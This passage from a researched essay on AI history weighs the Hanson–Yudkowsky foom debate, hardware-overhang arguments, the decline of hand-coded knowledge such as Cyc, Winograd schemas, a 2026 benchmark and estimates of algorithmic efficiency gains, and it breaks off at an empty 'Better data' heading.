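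### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what was missing

In 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI might suddenly improve itself from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent and Hanson below 1 per cent. Both thought software was limiting AI progress, but they disagreed about what kind of software was missing. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a live debate from 2011.

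Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, a vast stock of facts, skills and small improvements. He compared a mind to a city. Cities work well because they get a great many details right, so nobody expects a theorist to discover a deep law of cities and use it to design one suddenly far better than New York. His example was Doug Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build better tools with computers, then use those tools to build better ones. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

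Yudkowsky thought the missing part was architecture, the basic design of the thinking process, and that perhaps ten insights would be enough. He argued that humans dominate chimpanzees because they have better brains, and that no amount of content would make up the difference. He also thought an AI could improve itself in a way Engelbart could not, because a better text editor doesn't change its user's brain, while an AI that invents a better way to store memories can install it in itself and be better at the next problem.

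The distinction is sound, since Engelbart's tools mostly reduced what Brooks called accidental difficulty and left the thinking to people. But it shows only that AI self-improvement would be a new kind of process, not how fast it would go.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible. He thought the project had collected knowledge of "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and expected serious AI projects to import it. He also thought that Cyc's having only a small share of common sense was a reason not to expect human-level AI soon. Yudkowsky called almost all of Cyc's knowledge "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. He thought Deep Blue would play chess just as well, while Cyc might still count and check simple logic but would know nothing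 about the real world. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random one would also leave that person unable to converse.

Hanson's reply shows that the test proves less than Yudkowsky wanted. Cyc's reasoning program would draw the same conclusions if its symbols were renamed consistently, and only its human readers would be confused. But the test does reveal how much of a program's apparent understanding comes from people recognizing familiar words in its symbols, which was one more reason to distrust a count of Cyc's entries.

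In a comment on their blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted more specifically that AI that could use Cyc should be feasible well before AI that could use ordinary human writing. AI that could use ordinary writing came first. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast and might have the wrong content or format. In the same post, he also wrote that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which was a good description of what soon happened with neural networks.

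Yudkowsky expected computing power to matter much less. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, because a much better algorithm may exist. But anyone who planned around his guess would have badly underestimated how much computing power the leading AI systems of the next decade used.

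*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about 15 years after the debate began, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc and with Hanson on computing power. It finds the importance of content hard to judge. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that he had always thought narrow programs could progress quickly without much content. Language models, which are far more general, learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

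On balance, this favours Hanson's view that general AI needs a lot of accumulated human content, although he, like Lenat, was wrong about the form that content had to take.

### Why a late arrival might be a sudden one

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that the software bottleneck argument should make people more worried about what happens once the bottleneck is overcome. Most people who made the argument found it reassuring, because it meant there was plenty of time before then.

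*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from the argument by Moravec and others that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. In a summary of their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that the link between hardware and AI performance was weak in many areas. Since 1970, he wrote, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically.

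Sandberg thought the likely reason was that some discoveries have to wait for others. Researchers cannot take the next step until they have designed an experiment, run it and seen the results. So 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot do what 1,000 people do in ten years, although both groups put in 10,000 person-years. Brooks had found a similar limit within a single team, where communication took up the time. Sandberg's limit applies to a whole field, even if its teams never talk to each other.

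Meanwhile, hardware keeps improving. This creates a hardware overhang, which is computing power that already exists when the software able to use it arrives. Suppose a computer just powerful enough to run one human-level AI at human speed costs $32 million, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, growing 32-fold in ten. The table shows how many copies of the AI a project could run if it always had $32 million worth of the latest hardware.

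| Year | Software ready in year 0 | Software ready in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 copy | None |
| 2 | 2 copies | None |
| 4 | 4 copies | None |
| 6 | 8 copies | None |
| 8 | 16 copies | None |
| 10 | 32 copies | 32 copies |

Instead of 32 copies, the project might run one AI at 32 times human speed, if the program could use the extra hardware that way. It would then do a year's thinking in about 11 days. In this example, the ten-year delay leaves the number of copies in year 10 unchanged but removes the ten years in which people could have got used to one copy, then two, then four. A 20-year delay would produce a jump from none to 1,024 copies.

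Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, fairly gradual transition limited by hardware growth, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He wrote that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition. He thought a sharp transition would be more dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared and the leading project would be tempted to neglect safety. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, gave similar reasons for expecting fast progress after the first human-level AI, and wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

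The argument is a useful correction to the idea that a slow start implies a slow finish, but its two halves are in tension. If 10,000 researchers cannot speed up a chain of discoveries, then 32 copies of an AI, or 32,000, may not be able to speed up the next one either. Running a single AI faster would shorten the thinking between experiments, but not experiments that take a fixed time. A hardware overhang therefore guarantees a sudden increase in machine labour, but it would suddenly speed up discovery only if labour or thinking time had been the bottleneck.

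Shulman and Sandberg's sharp transition also requires the final piece of software to make a large difference by itself. If programs improve in many small steps, as Hanson expected, weaker systems will use new hardware as it appears, and people will see the change coming.

Finally, the example assumes that a human-level AI needs a fixed amount of computing power. Developers who lack good software may be able to compensate with more of it, as Moravec's text-reading programs did. The first capable system would then arrive as soon as somebody could afford a crude and wasteful version, and would need nearly all the hardware its makers could buy. But if the system learns, most of that hardware may go into training. Suppose training occupies 1,000 computers for three months and one computer can then run a finished copy. When training ends, the makers can run 1,000 copies on the machines they already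 have, even though they never had to wait for the software.

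## Learning from data replaces hand-written knowledge, from 2012

From 2012 onwards, the most successful AI developers stopped writing down what their programs needed to know and instead used neural networks, a decades-old method, to learn it from photographs, games and text. They used far more computing power than earlier researchers had. Some of these programs learned the kind of common sense that Lenat had set out to enter by hand, which makes them the best test of the hand-coding premise.

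### How a network learns that lemons are sour

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Programmers choose the form of the calculation but start the parameters at random values. Training then changes them step by step, using a procedure called gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. The training program uses calculus to work out how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

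A language model trains by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whatever comes next.

Suppose a tiny model can finish "Lemons taste" only with "sour" or "sweet", and has one parameter, s. The probability it gives to "sour" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 50 per cent when s is zero. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. For a fixed step size, each training step raises s in proportion to 1 − p if that word was "sour" and lowers it in proportion to p if it was "sweet".

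| Next word in the text | s before | Probability of "sour" | Loss | s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sour | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| sour | 0.50 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| sweet | 0.88 | 71% | 1.23 | 0.17 |
| sour | 0.17 | 54% | 0.61 | 0.63 |

If "sour" follows nine times in ten and the steps are small, s settles near 2.2, which gives "sour" a probability of 90 per cent. Nobody has written a rule that lemons are sour, or an exception for the occasional sweet one.

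With one parameter, this is only a roundabout way of counting. A real network uses the same parameters for every phrase, so a training step on a sentence about lemons also shifts its predictions about limes. That sharing lets it handle sentences that were not in its training data.

*microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of code. The program has 4,192 parameters and learns to predict the next letter in a list of 32,000 first names. It chooses among 27 symbols (the 26 letters and an end-of-name marker), so random guessing gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely symbols. The program can then invent names such as "karia" and "liole".

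Lenat reasonably objected to learning from text on the grounds that writers leave out common sense because their readers already have it. But a model can lower its loss by learning things that the text never states. If a character cannot fit a trophy into a suitcase and goes out to buy a bigger one, a model that has learned something about sizes will predict the word "bigger" more easily. Text written for people therefore already contained common sense indirectly, and nobody had to enter it by hand.

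### Photographs, board games and text

The result that changed most minds came from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network won with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.2 million photographs. On the test photographs from the 2010 contest, its error rate was 17.0 per cent with five guesses and 37.5 per cent with one.

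Earlier vision programs relied on features that people designed, such as particular ways of describing edges. The winning network learned its own features, although people still labelled every photograph. Davis had observed that in vision, as in some other fields, the best software tended to level off well below human ability.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In 2017 AlphaZero started with only the rules and used one learning method to reach superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

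Parnas and Fred Brooks had doubted that methods for different problems would have much in common. AlphaZero was a narrow counterexample, since board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games at no risk.

Language models were a broader example. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.6 billion parameters by Karpathy's count. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion and nearly the same design. OpenAI trained both only to predict text. If a user typed a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 would often translate it. It also answered general-knowledge questions and did simple sums, with many mistakes. Nobody had written a program for any of these tasks, so GPT-3's performance counted against the programming-effort premise as well as the hand-coding premise.

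### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of training by trial and error, drew a general rule from such cases. He argued that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge the obvious way to improve a program. This works at first, but computing gets much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Search and learning can use the extra computing power, while hand-built knowledge mostly cannot, and it complicates the program in ways that hinder search and learning.

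The earliest example in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, in which statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. By the time Sutton wrote the essay, computer vision had also abandoned hand-designed features.

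Lenat and Sutton both thought the contents of a mind were enormously complex. Lenat concluded that people should start entering them by hand, while Sutton concluded that people should build in only the methods for discovering them.

Sutton's essay explains well that hand-coding kept attracting able people because every rule they added helped for a while. The essay is less useful for forecasting, because he chose four successes in hindsight and did not say how long "the long run" would be. He also did not discuss work such as payroll, where the rules are arbitrary and somebody has to state them.

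The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not Fred Brooks, of *The Mythical Man-Month*) replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that learning removes the need for human ingenuity, because the work just shifts to designing each network, planning its training and labelling its data. The ImageNet winner was a convolutional network, so its designers had built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Networks could make absurd mistakes when their designers left something out. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People don't make that mistake because they know stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recognise an object's colour in changing light.

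Rodney Brooks was right that the work moves, and anyone who estimates how much work AI takes has to count the new work too. But the new work can apply to many more problems than the old. A Cyc assertion about masons helps mainly with questions about masons, while the idea behind convolution helps with photographs of any subject. Brooks also wrote that most problems needed their own network design, which became less true as developers found that one design, the transformer, worked for text, images and sound.

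His warning about cost has held up better. He said training was already too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments, and the leading models of the 2020s have come from companies with very large budgets. He thought this could not last, but it has continued so far.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue for agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people. By that standard, language models are a halfway case, because nobody entered their knowledge by hand but people wrote most of the text it came from.

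### Winograd schemas

Lenat argued in 1995 that statistics about words could not settle which kind of pen is meant in "The box is in the pen". In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test based on a similar idea. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The program receives one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to choose between the two nouns. Guessing scores 50 per cent on average, and so does a simple rule such as always choosing the nearer noun.

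The rules excluded pairs with an obvious shortcut. One rejected pair said that women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", but pills cannot be pregnant. Another said that a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", which was too easy because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Davis, the critic of Cyc, wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour.

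At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1 per cent in 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on a slightly smaller set, and by November another group had reached 90.1 per cent. The successful systems were language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on pronoun problems.

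When Levesque proposed the test, it seemed reasonable to suppose that a program would need common sense to pass. After programs passed, Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, concluded that solving the schemas did not show common sense. Others had given the same warning years earlier, which weakens the charge that they were moving the goalposts. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis by email that the test would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without understanding. It also proved very hard to check that a schema had no shortcut, because nobody could say which words tend to occur together in all the text a program might have seen.

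So a score of 90 per cent is weak evidence of general common sense. It is much stronger evidence against the hand-coding premise. Nobody had entered rules about trophies and suitcases, though in 2011 even the test's designers expected that a program would need such knowledge in some form. No direct comparison with Cyc is possible, because Cycorp never published results on a public benchmark.

### Humanity's First Exam

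Researchers at Google returned to easy questions in November 2026 with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 of them. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. For a stricter score, Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into 136 families, each containing one question and three close variants, and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The five best models averaged 86 per cent on this score, and the highest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

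Scores were bound to fall, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries and would get 97.5 per cent of questions right four times out of four, so it answered nearly every question either always correctly or always wrongly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

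The consistent failures closely resemble the brittleness of expert systems. McCarthy had complained that those systems usually gave no warning when they went wrong, and the same was true of most of these models. When they failed a question, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative answer in 7 per cent of cases, Google's in 14 per cent and Anthropic's in 39 per cent.

But a doctor could at least learn that MYCIN covered meningitis and blood infections and not cholera, whereas nobody can draw such a boundary for the newer models. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one question and got the three close variants right every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A user who tests a model on three similar cases may therefore learn little about a fourth.

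Someone had to add each missing bacterium to MYCIN, whereas a new version of a model can improve on many kinds of question at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 per cent on the strict measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent.

Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On questions with text alone, the nine best models scored 83 to 97 per cent on the strict measure. The exam provides little evidence about Cyc's subject in particular, because only 16 of its questions fell under common sense and basic physics.

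It also exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development and at least three of four people had answered correctly. Even after this selection, individuals working without tools answered only 90.8 per cent of the original versions correctly. Nobody gave people the strict test, but if their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right about one time in five. So the best models are at least as reliable as people on these questions overall, but they fail on different ones, and people are poor at predicting which.

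### Marcus's case for built-in structure

Gary Marcus, later Lenat's co-author, had predicted much of this. In two papers from January 2018, he argued that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, needed far more examples than people do, coped badly when a situation differed from its training data, and had no natural way to use existing knowledge. Infants seem to begin life with some grasp of objects, places and causes, and Marcus thought machines needed a similar start. He did not accept AlphaZero as a counterexample, because its designers had given it the rules of each game and a method of searching ahead. Flagship Pioneering's interview with him and Rodney Brooks summarizes the complaints in its title, *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, where "greedy" refers to the need for large amounts of data.

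In 2020 GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples, although nobody had built in any knowledge of objects, places or causes. This seriously weakened the claim that such built-in structure was necessary. The claim that neural networks need more data than people still held, because GPT-3 had first trained on hundreds of billions of words, far more than any child hears.

The complaint about changed situations also still partly holds. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model missed a detail that the question's author had changed, and so solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This is the kind of error Marcus described, though the best models made few errors of any kind on the exam.

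Explicit rules have remained useful outside neural networks. Kelly and colleagues mention a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed logical rules. Lenat and Marcus had proposed a similar arrangement in 2023, in which Cyc would check what a language model wrote. Checking proofs is much easier, though, because common sense lacks the agreed rules that mathematics has.

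Some researchers still want the resource that Lenat tried to build. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write that a comprehensive store of knowledge, reminiscent of Cyc, remains a goal in AI. Ken Forbus, who had defended Cyc's achievements, is one of the paper's 32 authors. Such a store could help people check what models write, but it is no longer plausible that progress in AI depends on building one first.

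### Six hundred lines of code

Language models grew enormously while the code that defines them hardly grew, although Lanier had expected software to become more tangled as it grew. *nanoGPT*, an earlier program by Karpathy, has about 300 lines that define the model and 300 that train it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on one machine with eight processors. A programmer can get a larger model mainly by changing a few settings, such as the number of layers.

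| System | What people wrote | What the system holds |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 lines of code | 4,192 parameters |
| nanoGPT | About 600 lines of code | 124 million parameters |
| Cyc | About 30 million assertions, and the software to reason with them | The same 30 million assertions |

The middle column matters most for the hand-coding premise, and it shows a very large difference. The last column does not compare amounts of knowledge, because the two systems store facts differently. A person can read a Cyc assertion such as "Surgeons are doctors" and delete it if it is wrong. A network may spread the same fact over thousands of parameters that also help with other facts.

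The line counts somewhat understate the code these models need, because nanoGPT relies on a large library of other people's code. microgpt uses no such library, so the learning does not depend on one, and Karpathy describes everything beyond its 200 lines as "just efficiency". But efficiency can determine whether training takes a week or a lifetime, and developers who train across thousands of chips need far more code. Even so, Kurzweil, who had allowed for 23 million bytes, was right that a short program could be enough to start a learning process.

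The record on Wirth's complaint about speed is mixed. Larger models use up hardware gains, but they also give users new abilities. Some of the extra computing is wasted. On Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced about 12 times as much hidden reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, and scored no better. However, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

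The strongest evidence for the bloat premise concerns the software around the model. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to estimate that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code", which moves data in and out of the learning program. On that estimate, 600 lines of learning code would need at least 11,400 lines of glue code. The percentages are a rough judgment, not a measurement, and they predate systems like GPT-3.

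Learning also creates a new kind of dependency, which dividing a program into modules does little to prevent. A change to one input can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a shop switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the data to ease the transition. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions go wrong even though nobody has changed the model.

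This is Lanier's legacy problem again, except that the hidden dependencies are in the data instead of the code. It makes AI products more expensive to run, but it has had less effect on how fast the models themselves improve. A developer can discard last year's parameters and train a new set, while Lanier's programmers could seldom replace old code that way. Customers who built products around the old model then have to retest them all.

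## How fast AI software has improved, 2012 to 2026

When Grace compared hardware and algorithms in 2013, most of the usable data came from fields such as chess and optimisation. Neural networks made it possible to measure progress in AI directly, by tracking how much training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. AI software progress is the fall in that amount over time through better algorithms or data. Most estimates put it well above the rate at which hardware improves, which contradicts the claim that software lags behind. But the estimates differ enormously, and experiments from 2025 suggest that part of what they measure is growth in computing power.

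### Two ways to measure it

Suppose a developer needed 10^24 operations to train a model to a certain test score in 2023, but only 10^23 in 2025. The compute-efficiency gain is ten. If the developer still uses 10^24 operations in 2025, the resulting model is as good as one that would have taken 10^25 operations with 2023 software. The effective compute is therefore 10^25 operations, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

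One way to estimate the gain is to track the least compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The compute required halved roughly every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

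Few researchers can afford to retrain today's large models, so they usually work from published scores and estimates of training compute. This leaves only a handful of models to compare at each level of capability, and so few comparisons can mislead. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI (2026) gives an extreme example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after a rival released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone, at a fivefold gain every month, would give a gain of 244 million times a year.

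The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its equation predicts the log-odds of a model's score on a broad test from its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Being released in the last third of the period instead of the first added about 0.69, equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, or by roughly 3.5 a year.

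A statistical model uses more data, but its estimates are only as reliable as its assumptions. Ho assumed in an earlier study that every developer's software was equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues allowed for differences between developers and found that even two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

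### The estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tracked fixed levels of capability instead. His estimate depended heavily on how he averaged across those levels. The median was 16× per year, while a weighted average was 60×.

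*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses both methods and places models that took different tests on a single scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Source | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
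|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Fixed capability, retrained models | 1.7 times | None given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Mainly statistical model | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | Fixed capability | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Fixed capability | 10 times | 2 to 400 (range of results) |
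| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho (2026) | Personal best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's best guess is higher than some of the estimates partly because it includes post-training, the training a model gets after it learns to predict text. Companies publish little about how much compute post-training uses, so the other figures mostly leave out improvements in it. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but doubted it was a coincidence that different approaches all allowed for severalfold gains each year.

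Work later in 2026 has not narrowed the range much. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, still quoted estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, relies on lower figures, which convert to about 2.7 times a year for language models, 2.5 for image recognition and 3.2 for the cost of running language models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement among these three figures is somewhat reassuring, but all three describe the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, and none covers everything developers do after the first stage of training.

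### Against hardware

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate it grows 58-fold in ten years, while software that improves threefold a year improves about 59,000-fold. Even software that improves twofold a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, improves faster than hardware.

Software and hardware progress are roughly level if hardware means all the computing that developers use, not just what a dollar buys. Spending on computing hardware has also grown by about 2.5 times a year, and the compute in the largest training runs by about 4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute at 5 times a year and the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times a year.

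Better software also seems to have done less to improve the most capable models than to reduce the compute needed to match earlier ones. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models in their data. But the compute that major developers needed for a modest score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold in about two years.

Comparing two models casts doubt on the highest estimates. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. If software efficiency had improved tenfold each year, V3's software would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho points out that the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

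### Small experiments and a missing factor of 350

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implied that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They built a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They also compared it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time and that transformers began to replace in 2017.

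No single improvement was worth a factor of four. At the smallest scale, the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer was worth 6.28. The team then added published estimates for three things it had not tested:

- a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each word
- a factor of 3 for better datasets
- a factor of 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces

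Multiplied together, these come to about 60. Something else had to account for the remaining factor of 350 or more.

The likely answer is that the switch from LSTMs to transformers was a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows as developers use more training compute. In tests of both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with about 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient with about 3 × 10^16.

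A rough calculation shows how quickly such a benefit can grow. It assumes that the gain follows a power law, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the gain by a fixed factor. Between the two measurements, compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose by a factor of 26/6.3, or about 4.1, so the exponent is ln 4.1 / ln 30, or about 0.42.

| Training compute (operations) | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
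|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3 times | Measured |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26 times | Measured |
| 10^18 | About 110 times | Power law |
| 10^20 | About 760 times | Power law |
| 10^23 | About 14,000 times | Power law |

Gundlach and colleagues' own total for the largest models of 2025, at close to 10^23 operations, is a 21,400-fold gain. Their more detailed method includes the untested factor of 2 for mixture of experts, so the two figures agree reasonably well. In their breakdown, the move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 846. A further factor of nearly 10 came from Chinchilla scaling, which corrected earlier advice that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. That mistake wasted more compute as models grew. All the other innovations together contributed a factor of only about 2.5.

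The agreement is little evidence that the total is right, because both figures depend on the same extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so an estimate at 10^23 extrapolates to more than a million times as many. Small errors grow over that distance. If the second measurement had been 20 instead of 26, the power law would give about 3,300 times at 10^23, and a measurement of 33 would give about 50,000 times.

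The experiments may also understate how well LSTMs perform. Engineers have spent years learning to scale up transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap with transformers. The experiments are good evidence that some improvements depend on scale, but they only weakly support any particular number at the frontier.

### Growth in computing that looks like better software

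Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year, but with four times as much compute each time. By the power law above, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. A researcher who compared its models with LSTMs would report rapid software progress, even though only the compute had changed.

Gundlach and colleagues project that if developers keep scaling up a modern transformer with mixture of experts, its gain over LSTMs will grow by 63 per cent a year through 2028. Its gain over an ordinary transformer will stay constant at a factor of two. A rate of software progress therefore means little without the older method used for comparison and the amount of compute.

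The usual estimates hide this because they count as software progress any growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists measure productivity, and gives an extreme case in which the method fails. In that case, capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. If compute is 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further has no effect until compute increases.

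*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes Gundlach and colleagues' total improvement of 6,930 times for 2012 to 2023 and removes the part that depends on scale. This leaves a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 9 per cent a year, which is much slower than hardware improved. But the calculation leaves out most of the gains from better data, and it would be unfair to give the transformer no credit, because an LSTM would have wasted much of the extra compute.

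Comparisons of models trained with similar amounts of compute also provide direct evidence of progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from such comparisons.

A public competition gives a lower figure. Since 2024, programmers have raced to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, using a fixed dataset and one machine with eight processors. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach finds that the results fit a gain of about 1.6 times a year since 2019. Some of the tricks probably work only on small networks, so this figure may be too high for larger ones.

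At the scale of GPT-2, software and hardware have improved at about the same speed. The largest version of GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Starting from the higher estimate, the cost fell 74-fold. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10 and fewer operations for about 3, which leaves about 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips. The last two are software gains and multiply to about 7.5, slightly less than the hardware factor, though Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

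### Better data

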